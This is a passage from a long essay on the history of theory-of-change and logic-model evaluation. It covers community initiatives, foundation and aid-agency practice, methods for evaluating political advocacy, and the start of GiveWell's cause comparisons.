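Evaluators elsewhere often failed to test the theories they wrote down. In the 1997 article that Rogers revisits, Weiss reports on about thirty studies she had inspected with a graduate student, Jo Birckmayer. Many did not collect data on crucial parts of the theory. In one study of a school program on healthy eating, researchers compared how fully teachers taught the lessons with what pupils learned and intended to eat, but the published analysis left out the psychological changes that were supposed to connect the two. A study of a program to prevent teenage drug use was more useful for revising the program because it identified which steps to fix. The program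 relied on parents, but the researchers found that few took part, and that those who did failed to monitor their children's friendships because they were convinced the friends did not use drugs.

In the roundtable's own 2004 assessment, Auspos and Kubisch found that the theories of change were inadequate "in virtually every case". Some were so vague that the links between activities and results had to be taken on faith. Others listed so many actions and results that nobody could tell which ones mattered. Evaluators collected more data than they could make sense of. Planning and start-up often took three years or more, so even a five-year evaluation covered little of an initiative's time at full strength. Most of the evaluations described whether an initiative could be carried out but provided little information about whether it worked.

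Auspos and Kubisch blame a shortage of good research into how communities change. Kubisch and colleagues later reported that there was no empirical evidence for an idea central to the whole movement, that increasing a community's capacity improves its residents' lives. They added that funders had been unwilling to pay for the research needed to find out.

The approach had more success as a planning tool. The sponsors, managers and evaluators of the San Francisco Beacon Initiative all credited their theory of change with keeping the work on track and focusing the evaluation on a few outcomes. But *The Development and Use of a Theory of Change to Align Programs* (DuBow and Litzler, 2018) describes an American nonprofit for women in technology whose first diagram, from 2009, made so little sense to the staff that they used it only as a slide for a funder's visit. Later versions, which took years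 of revision, were useful to both staff and evaluators.

Evaluators also tried theories of change in England's Health Action Zones, which the government had set up to improve health in poor areas. In *Evidence, Understanding and Complexity*, Barnes, Matka and Sullivan (2003) discuss the approach's limits in capturing the many different processes of change that the zones were trying to promote.

Auspos and Kubisch single out three American evaluations that went further in making a causal case. All three followed a theory of change with interim outcomes, but their evaluators also worked hard to estimate a counterfactual. For Jobs-Plus, an employment program, they used random assignment to create a pool of control communities. For Plain Talk, they used a statistical model to project what pregnancy rates would have been without the program. For the federal Empowerment Zones and Enterprise Communities,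 they compared job growth inside the zones with that in neighbouring and similar areas. The evaluators used the theory to decide what to measure and when, but they still needed a comparison to estimate how much difference the program had made.

These programs were also more centrally managed and more narrowly focused than most community initiatives, and their national sponsors had fixed the main components and outcomes in advance. Auspos and Kubisch doubt that the same methods would suit the initiatives Weiss had written about, in which residents make many of the choices as they go along.

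## Foundations and aid agencies adopt the tool, 1996 to 2015

In 1996 United Way of America, the national body for local charity fundraisers, published a manual that taught charities to measure their results with a logic model. Aid agencies had demanded logical frameworks since the 1970s, but American charities had mostly encountered program theories through evaluators, often after a program had started. By 2007, Rogers observed, many funders wanted proposals to include a logic model or program theory.

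An evaluator writes down a program's theory to find out whether it is true, while an applicant writes one to get money and has good reason to make every step look secure. Many of the later complaints about theories of change stem from this difference.

### The Kellogg guide

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) contains a widely copied template. The foundation began work on the guide after a program director asked for user-friendly tools for grantees in Latin America and the Caribbean. The template has the usual five boxes, from inputs to impact, which are read as a series of if-then statements. Short-term outcomes should appear within one to three years, longer-term outcomes within four to six, and impact within seven to ten. The foundation acknowledged that impact often came after its funding ended, so it would usually have to judge a grant by the earlier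 boxes.

The guide's first example is a family trip from Charleston to Des Moines. The inputs include flight schedules and frequent flyer miles, the output is a set of tickets, the outcome is an enjoyable vacation, and the impact is "continued good family relations". When the family changes planes in Charlotte, it knows it is on course because airlines have flown the route thousands of times. Few social programs follow such a well-tested route, so good attendance at a parenting class is much weaker evidence that children will be better off.

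A later chapter shows grantees how to add the reasons behind the boxes in their diagrams. The foundation noticed that applicants were increasingly using these fuller models to argue for their grant proposals. It also recommended logic models for marketing, and told grantees to keep revising them. Using a model to win support conflicts with revising it, since a charity that has just won a grant with a diagram may hesitate to tell the funder that the diagram was wrong.

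*Using a Logic Model* (2021), a handout on the website of a Kansas state body, still refers applicants to the foundation's diagram and says that funders commonly require a logic model.

### Backward mapping, step by step

The Aspen roundtable and ActKnowledge, a research organisation in New York, taught groups to start from the goal. Anderson, who worked on the method at the roundtable, found that simply asking people for their assumptions "produced a lot of blank stares", so the roundtable broke the task into steps.

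ActKnowledge and the Aspen Institute's *Guided Example* (2003) follows Project Superwomen, a real program in which a social service provider, a job training centre and a domestic violence shelter helped survivors of abuse find work. The steps are:

1. Agree on the long-term goal and the first assumptions. The goal was long-term employment at a livable wage. The designers assumed that trades such as plumbing and carpentry paid better than the jobs women usually got, and that women could find work in them.
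2. Map backward from the goal by asking what must already be in place. The women would need coping skills, marketable skills and appropriate workplace behaviour. For those, they would need counselling, classes and internships. Before that, they would have to hear about the program, arrange child care and enrol.
3. Choose an indicator for each outcome, specifying who should change, how many of them, by how much and by when. For the goal, graduates had to keep a job for at least six months and earn at least $12 an hour.
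4. Decide what the program will do. The designers listed 13 activities, from an outreach campaign to help with finding permanent jobs. On the diagram, dashed arrows mark steps that need one of these activities, and solid arrows mark steps that should follow without one.
5. Write a narrative that explains the whole plan in ordinary language.

The order of the later steps varies. *How Does Theory of Change Work?*, on the method's own website, makes assumptions a separate stage and puts activities before indicators. But every version leaves activities until after the backward mapping. In *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, Anderson tells facilitators to have people imagine unlimited power and resources while they draw the map, and to ban verbs from it. This is sensible because a charity that offers counselling will otherwise tend to draw a map on which counselling is the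 answer.

The map should contain only preconditions that are necessary for the goal, and together they should be sufficient. Project Superwomen's map doesn't meet this standard, because some survivors surely find well-paid work without learning a trade, and training isn't sufficient if nobody is hiring. The rule also makes it hard to include the alternative routes that Weiss had wanted evaluators to follow. If a woman can find work either through an internship or through a cousin who is an electrician, neither route is necessary, and a strict reading would remove both from the map. The rule is more useful for questioning pet projects than for describing how people find jobs.

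Anderson first saw the method purely as an evaluation exercise, but came to see it as a way to manage expectations. The roundtable published Anderson (2004), *Theory of Change as a Tool for Strategic Planning*, a report on early experiences with this wider use. Even USAID, which had commissioned the original logframe, later taught backward mapping. USAID Learning Lab's *What is this thing called 'Theory of Change'?* lists nearly the same steps.

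### "Did this happen?"

The new theories gave evaluators more to test. Coryn and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Theory-Driven Evaluation Practice From 1990 to 2009*, examined 45 published cases to see how closely evaluators followed the principles of the leading writers on theory-driven evaluation. They also used the cases to check claims by the approach's supporters and critics.

An evaluation can count as theory-driven even if it tests little of the program's theory. Rogers found that by 2007 evaluators were better than those in Weiss's 1997 survey at using a program's theory to choose what to measure, but many then checked only whether each step in the theory had happened. If women attended a program's classes and later found jobs, the evaluator recorded both without learning whether the classes had helped them find work.

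For a better model, Rogers points to work by Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley on security cameras in parking lots. Cameras might reduce car theft because guards catch thieves and remove them, or because thieves see the cameras and stay away. If cameras work by catching thieves, unwatched cameras should do little, and thefts should fall only after arrests rise. If they work by deterrence, unwatched cameras should also reduce theft, at least until thieves find out that nobody is watching. An evaluator can use uneven implementation to test these explanations, by comparing parking lots where the cameras were run differently.

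### Aid agencies return to the assumptions

Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) began working formally with theories of change in 2010. *Theory of Change Review* (James, 2011), written for Comic Relief, a British charity that funds other charities, drew on 32 interviews. *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development* (Vogel, 2012), written for DFID, drew on interviews with 40 people at 25 organisations.

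Many of Vogel's interviewees wanted to recover the analysis that the logframe was originally meant to prompt. In weak logframes, the assumptions column had become a place to put problems that seemed too hard. Vogel gives the crude example, "Policymakers will read the research". If they didn't, that counted as outside the project's scope. Interviewees also complained of a "missing middle" between a project's immediate results and the development it was meant to bring about.

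People in both reviews reported that theories of change made their programs clearer and exposed disagreements among colleagues. VSO, which sends volunteers abroad, told James that its partners used to lose interest when it went straight to logframes, and that telling the story of a change first made measurement easier. These reports are encouraging but weak evidence. Vogel found organisations partly through recommendations and self-nomination, which favours enthusiasts, and concluded that it was too early to tell whether the expected benefits were appearing.

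### When results change their own causes

Social programs also differ in how well a chain can describe them. In a 2008 article, Rogers distinguished their simple, complicated and complex aspects, borrowing the terms from health researchers Sholom Glouberman and Brenda Zimmerman. They had used following a recipe as an example of a simple problem, sending a rocket to the moon as a complicated one and raising a child as a complex one.

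A simple program gives much the same result wherever people follow the instructions. A complicated program has many parts and may involve several organisations or routes to the goal, but experts can plan how the parts fit together. Project Superwomen is an example of a complicated program, with three agencies and a mix of training and counselling. In a complex program, results alter the conditions that produced them. A small change can have a large effect once it passes a tipping point, and people may have to work out the next step as they go.

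Vogel reports that the team behind DFID's roads program in the Democratic Republic of Congo began by admitting that earlier programs had built roads without clearly producing development. Its new theory was that after a war, a road gives people an initial boost of confidence. Other support must then build on that confidence to create a "virtuous circle" of confidence in stability, and workers must maintain the road to keep the circle going.

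Suppose a new road raises confidence by 10 points on some scale, and each rise leads to another that is 80% as large, because traders return and their neighbours notice. The rises add up to 50 points. If potholes reduce that 80% to 50%, the total is only 20. The road and the first rise are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who checked only those two would miss the difference. A one-way chain from roads to trade to income has no place for this feedback loop. A diagram can include it, but the people drawing it then need to know how strong the loop is, and they rarely have the data after a war.

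The Congo team responded by coordinating with DFID's other work in the country and with a United Nations stabilisation strategy. It also added research throughout the program so that it could adjust the work as it went. The team expected the roads to increase the timber trade, a harm it could monitor but not entirely avoid.

### Goodhart's law

Complexity is a problem even when everyone tries to measure honestly. Targets add another problem, because people change their behaviour to meet them. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, worded by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

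Project Superwomen's indicators show how this could happen. The program reasonably admitted only women with enough literacy and maths for the training and lives stable enough to attend, since it couldn't afford to provide more basic help. But suppose a funder will renew the grant only if 90% of participants get and keep a job at $12 an hour. If staff choose the 20 applicants with the best work records, perhaps 18 succeed and the program keeps its grant, but 15 of them would have found such a job anyway, so it has helped only three. If staff choose 20 women with weaker records, perhaps only 12 succeed and the program loses its grant, even though it has helped ten of them, since just two would have succeeded alone.

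This can happen without anyone cheating. The job threshold is a fair indicator while staff use it to learn how graduates are doing, but it becomes misleading when their funding depends on it. Backward mapping puts an indicator on every step, which makes it easier to find where a program is failing but also gives a funder more numbers to turn into targets. Estimating the counterfactual would expose the problem, because strong applicants outside the program would do almost as well as those inside it. GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, includes such an estimate among the principles of theory-based impact evaluation.

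### An accountability ritual?

Some critics thought theories of change were developing the same problems as the logframe. Craig Valters, then a researcher at the London School of Economics, argued in a 2014 paper that pressure to satisfy donors could crowd out the honest reflection the approach was supposed to encourage. In a 2015 paper for the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, Valters urged agencies to put learning first, let local people lead, and treat a theory of change as a compass rather than a map.

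The experience of Hivos, a Dutch funder with 800 partner organisations, supports part of this charge. James reports that from 2007 Hivos ran workshops on theories of change, hoping to help partners think about results without imposing a rigid format. Most participants liked the workshops at first, but very few continued afterwards, even when Hivos offered money and consultants. Some complained that Hivos was imposing another kind of logic model, and others feared extra work because their other donors still wanted logframes. Most of the organisations James found using theories of change in poorer countries had started because of a funder or an international affiliate.

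Hivos then offered a longer learning process that partners could apply to join, and those in South America responded enthusiastically. This fits the advice of Vogel's interviewees, who felt strongly that a compulsory theory of change would soon become a "compliance exercise". James reports that DFID required its departments to include a theory of change when they sought funding for their own programs, but did not require one from its grantees.

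Defenders could also point to people who had changed their minds. In the foreword to *Creating Your Theory of Change* (Harries, Hodgson and Noble, 2014), a guide from the British charity consultancy NPC, the writer recalls colleagues who dismissed the idea as evaluation jargon and says experience proved them wrong. This is hardly independent evidence, since it appears in NPC's own guide to the method.

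The Congo roads program is better evidence that a required theory of change isn't always a ritual. DFID required the theory as part of its paperwork, yet writing it led the team to confront earlier failures and redesign the program. But the team wrote its theory before settling the design, and it could act on what it found. A small charity that fills in the same form to win a grant for work it has already promised to do has much less reason to look for mistakes.

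### Brest against Stannard-Stockton

Meanwhile, American philanthropists were arguing about whether funders should judge theories of change at all. Sean Stannard-Stockton, who ran an advisory firm for donors, thought a theory of change made sense in a "static landscape", where people could keep learning until they got it right. He saw social change as a "dynamic landscape", where past lessons might not apply, so he thought funders should concentrate on building great organisations.

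Paul Brest, the president of the Hewlett Foundation, replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2010. He compared an organisation to a horse and its theory of change to a carriage, and said the passengers need both. A strong organisation could not make up for a strategy that didn't work. Impact is often hard to measure for years, so in the meantime funders have to rely partly on whether the theory is plausible. Brest thought a funder with confidence in the theory would also find it easier to be patient.

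Brest accepted that theories are uncertain at first, and wanted funders to ask for stronger evidence as an organisation matures. His example is KIPP, a network of charter schools that began in the mid-1990s. Its theory came to depend on five principles: teachers expect a lot of every pupil, families choose to enrol, the school day is long, heads run their own schools, and everyone focuses on results. In 2000 the founders of the clothing company Gap gave KIPP a large sum based on anecdotes and a plausible theory. A 2005 evaluation compared KIPP pupils with similar pupils elsewhere, and by 2008 the network was ready for a randomized trial. Brest argued that if the trial found a large effect, funders could judge other schools partly by whether they followed the KIPP principles.

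Brest goes too far in that last step by treating a test of the program as a test of its theory. A trial that compares pupils who attend KIPP schools with pupils who don't can show that the schools work, but it can't show which of the five principles is responsible. If long days produce most of the benefit, a school could follow the other four principles faithfully and achieve little.

Brest was more persuasive about the limits of Stannard-Stockton's objection. He argued that a school or an after-school program can refine its theory over time, because next year's disadvantaged pupils will be much like this year's. He conceded that an election can overturn a political strategy overnight, so funders should let advocacy groups experiment with different theories and be slow to demand measurable impact. This gives Stannard-Stockton much of what he wanted, since a funder who lets a group keep changing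 its theory is relying heavily on the people who run it.

But those people still need a theory. Brest's example was California Forward, an organisation that wanted to reform the state's government. It had to work out whether a reform such as nonpartisan redistricting would actually improve government, and whose decisions it would have to influence to get the reform adopted. After a change of governor, it might have to work out again whom to influence, but it would still need an answer.

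## How evaluators learned to judge political advocacy, 2005 to 2019

The American Evaluation Association's annual conference had one session on advocacy in 2005 and fourteen in 2009. Foundations were putting more money into changing policy, because one law can reach more people than any program a charity could run, and they wanted to know what the money achieved. According to the Overseas Development Institute (ODI, 2017), a special journal issue on the subject, a guide to measurement and a new interest group within the association all appeared in 2007.

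Advocacy here means any attempt to change what a government or another institution decides. It includes research, publicity, protest, lobbying and lawsuits.

### Why campaigns don't follow a chain

A charity that wants a state legislature to pay for free school breakfasts might publish a study of hungry pupils. Newspapers cover the study, parents call their legislators, a committee chair sponsors a bill, and the bill passes. Written out as steps, this looks much like Weiss's chain for job training.

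Unlike job training, advocacy has opponents who can adapt. The political scientist Steven Teles and the former foundation official Mark Schmitt made this well-known argument in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011). They point out that flooding Congress with phone calls used to be an effective way to show mass support, but became nearly useless once everyone did it. Public interest lawsuits were a new weapon in the 1970s, until their targets set up organisations of their own and learned to push back. If parents' calls win the breakfast vote this year, that success may lead a taxpayers' group to arrange more calls next year, and the tactic could stop working.

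Many groups also push for change at the same time, and each has good reason to present itself as the decisive one. The US health care law of 2010 owed something both to academic research at Dartmouth on controlling costs and to political organising that wasn't mainly about health care.

Timing also makes advocacy hard to judge, because a cause can make no visible progress for decades and then succeed abruptly. Slow persuasion and litigation preceded the 2010 repeal of "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that kept openly gay people out of the US military. A funder who had checked for progress during a quiet year might have stopped funding the work that made repeal possible.

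Early victories can mislead too. A small reform may exhaust the campaign's supporters, alert its opponents or let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem. If the legislature pays for breakfasts in ten schools, that might be a step towards paying for them everywhere, or the charity might never win anything more.

### Who has to change, and how far

The evaluator Julia Coffman drew advocacy strategy as a grid instead of a line. One axis lists the audiences: the public, "influencers" such as journalists and business leaders, and decision makers. The other shows how far each audience has to move, from awareness to will to action. The grid in *The Advocacy Strategy Framework* first appeared in a 2008 paper that Coffman wrote for the James Irvine Foundation.

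Filled in for the breakfast campaign, it might look like this:

| | Public | Influencers | Decision makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Parents learn that many pupils arrive hungry | Editors learn what breakfasts would cost | Legislators read the study |
| Will | Parents come to see breakfasts as a priority | The teachers' union endorses the bill | The committee chair agrees to sponsor it |
| Action | Parents testify at a hearing | The union and local doctors lobby together | The legislature passes the bill |

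Each cell is an interim outcome that an evaluator can look for, but a campaign doesn't need outcomes in every cell. If the charity works only through the union and the chair, an evaluator shouldn't judge it by a poll of parents.

Coffman and Beer, in *The Advocacy Strategy Framework*, say that advocates had become frustrated with box-and-arrow diagrams, which were too linear and left out what other groups were doing. On the grid, advocates can also mark the positions of their allies and opponents. If the union is already trying to persuade the chair, the charity might do more good by focusing on parents.

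Like a bare logic model, though, the grid doesn't explain why the union's endorsement should make the chair more willing to sponsor the bill.

### Ten theories of policy change

Political scientists and psychologists have studied such links, and Stachowiak (2013), in *Pathways for Change*, summarises ten of their theories for advocates and funders. The brief updates one from 2008 and concentrates on US domestic policy. Five of the theories are "global", meaning that they explain how policy changes in general:

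| Theory | How policy changes | What the breakfast charity might do |
|---|---|---|
| Large leaps (Baumgartner and Jones) | Institutions protect the status quo for long periods. Sudden change becomes possible when people redefine an issue, new groups join in or attention surges | Present breakfast as a way to raise test scores, and recruit employers |
| Policy windows (Kingdon) | A chance opens when at least two of three things meet: a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics | Keep a costed bill ready for the next budget or election |
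| Coalition (Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith) | Groups that share core beliefs coordinate. They rarely win unless the defenders of the old policy lose power or a higher authority steps in | Join with doctors and churches, register voters, or go to court |
| Power politics (Mills and Domhoff) | A few people decide, or influence those who do | Get to know the chair and the governor's advisers |
| Regime (Stone) | Officials govern with the help of a stable, informal alliance, often including business | Win over a member of the alliance, or build a rival one |

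The other five are "tactical" theories about how the framing of a choice affects people's preferences, how news coverage affects which issues they think important, how communities gain power by organising, how people come to identify with a group, and how new ideas spread. A campaign can combine several tactical theories, but Stachowiak suggests that advocates may do better with one global theory at a time.

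The choice of theory matters to an evaluator because it can determine whether a finding is good or bad. Suppose few parents have heard of the breakfast bill after two years. This hardly matters under the power politics theory, but it is a serious failure for a campaign that relies on organising parents.

The research behind these theories often covers only some of the steps toward a new law. In the brief's diagrams, solid lines mark outcomes clearly stated in the original research, and dotted lines mark hypothetical ones. According to the theory of media influence, for instance, heavy coverage makes the public see an issue as important. That doesn't mean people will want the charity's solution, or that legislators will listen.

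### Asking people who follow politics

An evaluator also needs to tell whether an idea is getting closer to becoming law while nothing visible is happening. Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* helped popularise one method, the bellwether interview. Bellwethers are people, such as legislative aides, editors, lobbyists and business leaders, whose jobs require them to track many policy issues.

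The evaluator chooses people to interview, at least half of whom have no special connection to the issue, and tells them only that the interview is about state policy. The evaluator first asks which issues they think are at the top of the agenda, and only later asks about school breakfasts by name and whether the state is likely to adopt them soon. If three of 20 people mention school meals unprompted in the first year and nine do in the third, the issue has probably moved up the agenda. If people know the issue well but don't expect the state to act, the campaign may need to build political will instead of awareness.

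Two related methods use information from the advocates themselves. In policymaker ratings, several advocates score each legislator's support for the issue and influence over it, and rate their own confidence in those scores. In an intense period debrief, the evaluator interviews advocates soon after a burst of activity, such as the week of a vote, before they forget what they did and why.

Bellwether interviews are cheap, and they are hard for a campaign to game because the people interviewed don't know which issue the evaluator is studying. But they show only that an issue's place on the policy agenda has changed, and the charity, the union or a shocking news story could each have caused that change.

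### Did the campaign make a difference?

To work out who contributed, evaluators often turn to Mayne's contribution analysis. It has six steps, shown here for the breakfast campaign after the bill has passed:

1. Set out the question. Did the charity's study help persuade the committee chair to sponsor the bill, and how sure does the funder need to be?
2. Write the theory of change, including its assumptions and the rival explanations. The union was lobbying too, and a new federal grant had made breakfasts cheaper.
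3. Gather the evidence that already exists, such as the dates of meetings, press coverage and the chair's earlier votes.
4. Write a "contribution story" that says what the charity probably contributed, and look for its weak points. Perhaps nobody knows whether the chair read the study.
5. Collect new evidence on those weak points, for example from the chair's staff and from opponents of the bill.
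6. Revise the story, and repeat the earlier steps if it is still weak.

*Contribution of the Alive & Thrive–UNICEF advocacy efforts* (Michaud‐Létourneau, Gayard and Pelletier, 2019) used contribution analysis to study a campaign for better infant feeding policies in seven Southeast Asian countries. The aim was to document how far the campaign had achieved its policy goals and what had driven the changes.

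The fifth step is where most of the difficulty lies, because evidence varies so much in what it can prove. Process tracing, a method from political science, provides a way to sort it. ODI's *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy* includes a version of its four tests by the political scientist David Collier. Here they are applied to the claim that the study persuaded the chair:

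| Test | Evidence to look for | If the evaluator finds it | If it turns out not to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The chair attended the charity's briefing | The claim becomes a little more likely | The claim becomes a little less likely |
| Hoop | The chair had seen the study's findings before announcing support | The claim survives, but may still be false | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | A private email from before the announcement says the study changed the chair's mind | The claim is very likely true | The claim is only slightly weaker |
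| Doubly decisive | A full recording of the one meeting where the chair decided, with the study given as the only reason | The claim is true and its rivals fail | The claim fails |

Some rough numbers show why the tests differ. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 30% estimate that the study persuaded the chair. If it did, there is a 20% chance that such an email would turn up, since people rarely write these things down. If it didn't, the chance is 1%. Finding the email raises the estimate to about 90%, but not finding it only lowers it to 26%. With the hoop test, failing changes the estimate more than passing does. Suppose there is a 98% chance that the chair saw the findings early if the study was persuasive, and a 50% chance if it wasn't. Passing the test then raises the estimate from 30% to only 46%, while failing lowers it to less than 2%.

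The evaluator has to guess these probabilities, but writing them down makes it easier for others to disagree. It also guards against overrating flattering evidence. A letter from the chair thanking the charity after the vote is closer to a straw in the wind than a smoking gun, because politicians send such letters to nearly everyone who helped.

Even very good evidence of this kind covers only one link in the causal chain. The study may have persuaded the committee's chair, but the committee might have passed the bill without it.

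Evaluators often fall well short of these standards. *What Can We Learn From Qualitative Impact Evaluations* (Sharma Waddington, Umezawa and White, 2025) reviewed 36 evaluations of advocacy programs that the Dutch foreign ministry funded between 2016 and 2020 for about €1.2 billion. Two evaluations earned a "high confidence" rating for their causal claims, and 19 earned a medium one. Few tried to rule out other explanations. Many started interviews by asking about the program, which invites people to give it credit. The evaluations left the program's contribution unclear for 69% of reported outcomes in one group of programs and 82% in the other.

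They also mostly reported successes. Outcome harvesting, a common method, starts with changes that have already happened and then checks whether and how the program contributed to them, so it can easily miss campaigns that achieved nothing. A list of successes is a poor guide to advocacy if, as Sharma Waddington and colleagues suggest, advocacy resembles venture capital, where most investments fail and a few pay for the rest.

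The reviewers had only the written reports, and they suspect that some evaluators did more checking than they reported. Many of the evaluations also had other purposes, such as helping staff learn. Still, the evaluations covered most of one large donor's spending on advocacy programs, and readers could seldom tell how much difference the programs had made.

### Health reform and cap-and-trade

Teles and Schmitt thought the methods designed for social programs were almost useless for evaluating advocacy, and illustrated this with two American campaigns.

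Congress passed health care reform in 2010, after a campaign that took decades and included a prominent failure in the early 1990s. Advocates had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on media work, research, coalitions and grassroots organising. They had worked out the main policies well in advance, and foundations had brought in groups that might have blocked reform, such as small businesses.

The campaign for cap-and-trade, a system of tradable permits to limit greenhouse gas emissions, looked much the same. It lasted more than a decade and had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a well-funded alliance of environmental groups behind a single policy, and substantial support from large businesses, but the bill never reached the Senate floor.

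They wrote that the different results may have been mainly "dumb luck". If so, a funder who copied the health campaign's tactics would have little reason to expect the same success.

Two cases can't establish that, and the campaigns were less alike than the comparison suggests. By Teles and Schmitt's own account, health reformers had set aside tens of millions of dollars by 2007 for grassroots work aimed at key legislators. They mention nothing comparable for cap-and-trade. Perhaps that made the difference, or perhaps the Senate would have ignored the climate bill regardless. Nobody can rerun 2010 to find out, which supports their more modest point that one campaign's result is weak evidence of its quality.

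They drew two practical conclusions. The first was that funders should bet on many organisations and strategies, and judge the whole portfolio over as long a period as possible. Suppose a foundation makes ten grants, each with a 10% chance of changing a law. If it judges each grant by its own result, it will probably drop about nine groups that were just as good as the tenth. The chance that at least one of the ten grants succeeds is 65%.

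But ten grants are too few to judge by. If each had only a 5% chance of success, the foundation would have at least one success 40% of the time. A portfolio has to be large, or run for a very long time, before evaluators can use its results to tell good judgment from luck.

The long period also lets a funder see whether a victory lasts. Congress passed a celebrated tax reform in 1986, but later Congresses gradually undid it. Airline deregulation, by contrast, created conditions that made it hard to reverse.

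Teles and Schmitt also concluded that funders should evaluate the advocates instead of each campaign. A good organisation reads the political situation well, recruits talented people and changes tactics that stop working. To judge this, a grant officer should follow the politics closely, read what the organisation produces and find out whom its peers listen to. They compare the job to that of an intelligence analyst who pieces together a picture from unreliable sources.

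This approach seems right for causes that may take decades, since an organisation will have many chances to show its skill even if it seldom wins. The weak point is its reliance on reputation. MoveOn.org, their own example of a disruptive organisation, mobilised its members through repeated small actions and faced scepticism for years. A funder who had asked established advocates about it early on would probably have turned it down.

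### Nine conditions

The sharpest reply to Teles and Schmitt came from Redstone Strategy Group, a consultancy that had developed a scoring method with the Hewlett Foundation and others. *Assessing Advocacy* (Barkhorn, Huttner and Blau 2013) cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop reliable intuitions only in regular environments where they get a lot of practice, as chess players do. If politics is as chaotic as Teles and Schmitt believed, a grant officer has little chance to acquire the judgment they wanted funders to trust. For example, someone who has just won with a publicity campaign may overrate publicity for years.

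Their alternative is to score nine conditions, grouped into three stages, from 1 to 5, once as they are now and once as they should be after the campaign. A funder averages the scores within each stage to estimate that stage's chance of success, then multiplies the three chances together. The table below uses invented scores for the breakfast campaign and counts a score of 5 as 100% and a score of 1 as 20%.

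| Stage | Conditions | Without the campaign | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting on the agenda | Working institutions; open policy window; feasible solution | 4, 4, 4 (80%) | 4, 4, 4 (80%) |
| Adoption | Flexible plan; strong leader; influential coalition; mobilised public; powerful champions inside government | 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 (40%) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 (80%) |
| Implementation | An institution willing and able to carry out the policy | 4 (80%) | 4 (80%) |
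| Chance of success | | 26% | 51% |

The campaign adds about 26 percentage points. If free breakfasts are worth $40 million and the campaign costs $2 million, the expected benefit is roughly $5 per dollar spent. Barkhorn and colleagues call the added chance the campaign's "contribution", but it is an estimate of the counterfactual, and so a claim of attribution.

The Western Energy Project used the method in a campaign to limit oil shale leasing on public land. It estimated that its involvement had raised the chance of success from about one in five to about one in two. More usefully, the scoring showed the project that it was courting officials with no authority over the decision.

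The formula multiplies the stages together because, as Barkhorn and colleagues explain, strength in one area can't always make up for weakness in another. But it averages the scores within each stage, so a high score there can make up for a low one. If the breakfast campaign got a 1 for inside champions and top marks for everything else in the adoption stage, its chance of adoption would be 84%, higher than before, even though nobody powerful supports the bill.

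The method works better as a checklist than as a forecast. Its designers admit that the estimates have large margins of error, and they report individual cases but no comparison of many forecasts with outcomes. In one case, they estimated after the campaign had won that the support of nonprofits had contributed around 60% to a 2009 law protecting 1.2 million acres in Wyoming from drilling. Another consultancy, Arabella Advisors, later tested the framework and reworked it into seven elements.

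### Can a logic model handle advocacy?

Holley, Carr and King, staff of the Walton Family Foundation, went further in defending conventional methods. In *Advocacy Isn't "Soft"*, they argue that advocacy grants can have logic models and objective measures just as service programs do. They require each grantee to specify who will change what, by when, by how much, and how anyone will know. Yet Teles and Schmitt had named the same foundation as an example of a funder that backs strong organisations.

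Their main case is the New Teacher Project, which published a 2009 report on how American schools rated nearly all their teachers the same. Arne Duncan, the US education secretary, soon cited it in a speech. For a later report, the foundation expected media coverage first and then downloads from the project's website.

These measures can be verified, but they measure attention. Duncan's citation shows that he found the report useful, but it may not have changed his mind. He may already have wanted to change teacher evaluation and welcomed a good statistic to support his case. An evaluator using process tracing would want to know what he thought before he read the report.

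The foundation does allow grantees to change their targets during a grant, and the first report shows why. Its researchers set out to learn why schools rarely replaced poor teachers, but they found a wider problem with how schools evaluated all teachers, so they changed both their audience and their recommendations.

David Devlin-Foltz, who ran the Aspen Institute's advocacy evaluation program, took a middle position in a letter replying to Teles and Schmitt. He wrote that evaluators can rarely establish precisely who caused a change, but they can help advocates learn and improve. This standard is lower and easier to defend than the one the Walton staff set.

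### Practices of change

Most of these methods still assume that advocates can name the outcomes they want in advance. Three Dutch-based evaluators, Bodille Arensman, Cornelie van Waegeningh and Margit van Wessel, questioned this in *Twinning "Practices of Change" With "Theory of Change"* (2018). They drew on their experience of evaluating advocacy, especially a case study of a children's rights program. In their account, outcomes emerge during the work, as officials and allies respond to what advocates do, and those responses change what the advocates do next and sometimes what they are trying to achieve.

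They therefore propose pairing the theory of change with "practices of change", meaning what advocates do day to day and how they adjust to the people they deal with. Suppose an official tells the breakfast charity that there is no money for breakfasts but asks for help rewriting the rules on school lunches. If the charity accepts, an evaluator using only its original theory would conclude that it had departed from its plan. An evaluator who also studies its practices would ask why it accepted, what it gained for pupils, and whether it now has an ally for the next budget.

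*The Hidden Life of Theories of Change* (Ho, van Wessel and Tamas, 2020) studied a five-year partnership between the Dutch foreign ministry and three organisations, including Hivos. It examined the role a theory of change had played in one program, which carried out advocacy and trained others to do it in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

The 2018 case study illustrates how a plan can miss what advocates achieve, but it doesn't test whether evaluators who study practices judge more accurately than those who follow a plan. Studying practices also makes it easier to excuse failure, since a charity that never wins breakfasts can always point to something else that emerged. Weiss had worried about theories loose enough to fit any result. Advocates could guard against this by writing down, each time they change course, what they now expect to happen and by when.

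## GiveWell and early cause selection, 2007 to 2015

GiveWell looks for the charities that do the most good with each extra dollar, and publishes its reasoning for donors. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded it in 2007, after working in finance. Evaluators usually advise people who run a program, such as a job training course, and want to know which step is failing. GiveWell's donors can instead give their money to another charity, including one that works on a different problem in another country.

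### Job training and bed nets

In its first year, GiveWell promised $25,000 to the best applicant in each of five causes, including raising incomes in New York City. That December, in GiveWell's *When apples are better than oranges*, Hassenfeld wrote that he would keep the promise but wished he didn't have to. The employment charities he trusted most spent $10,000 to $50,000 for each person who became self-supporting. He expected $50,000 given to Population Services International, a health charity working in Africa, to save at least 50 lives.

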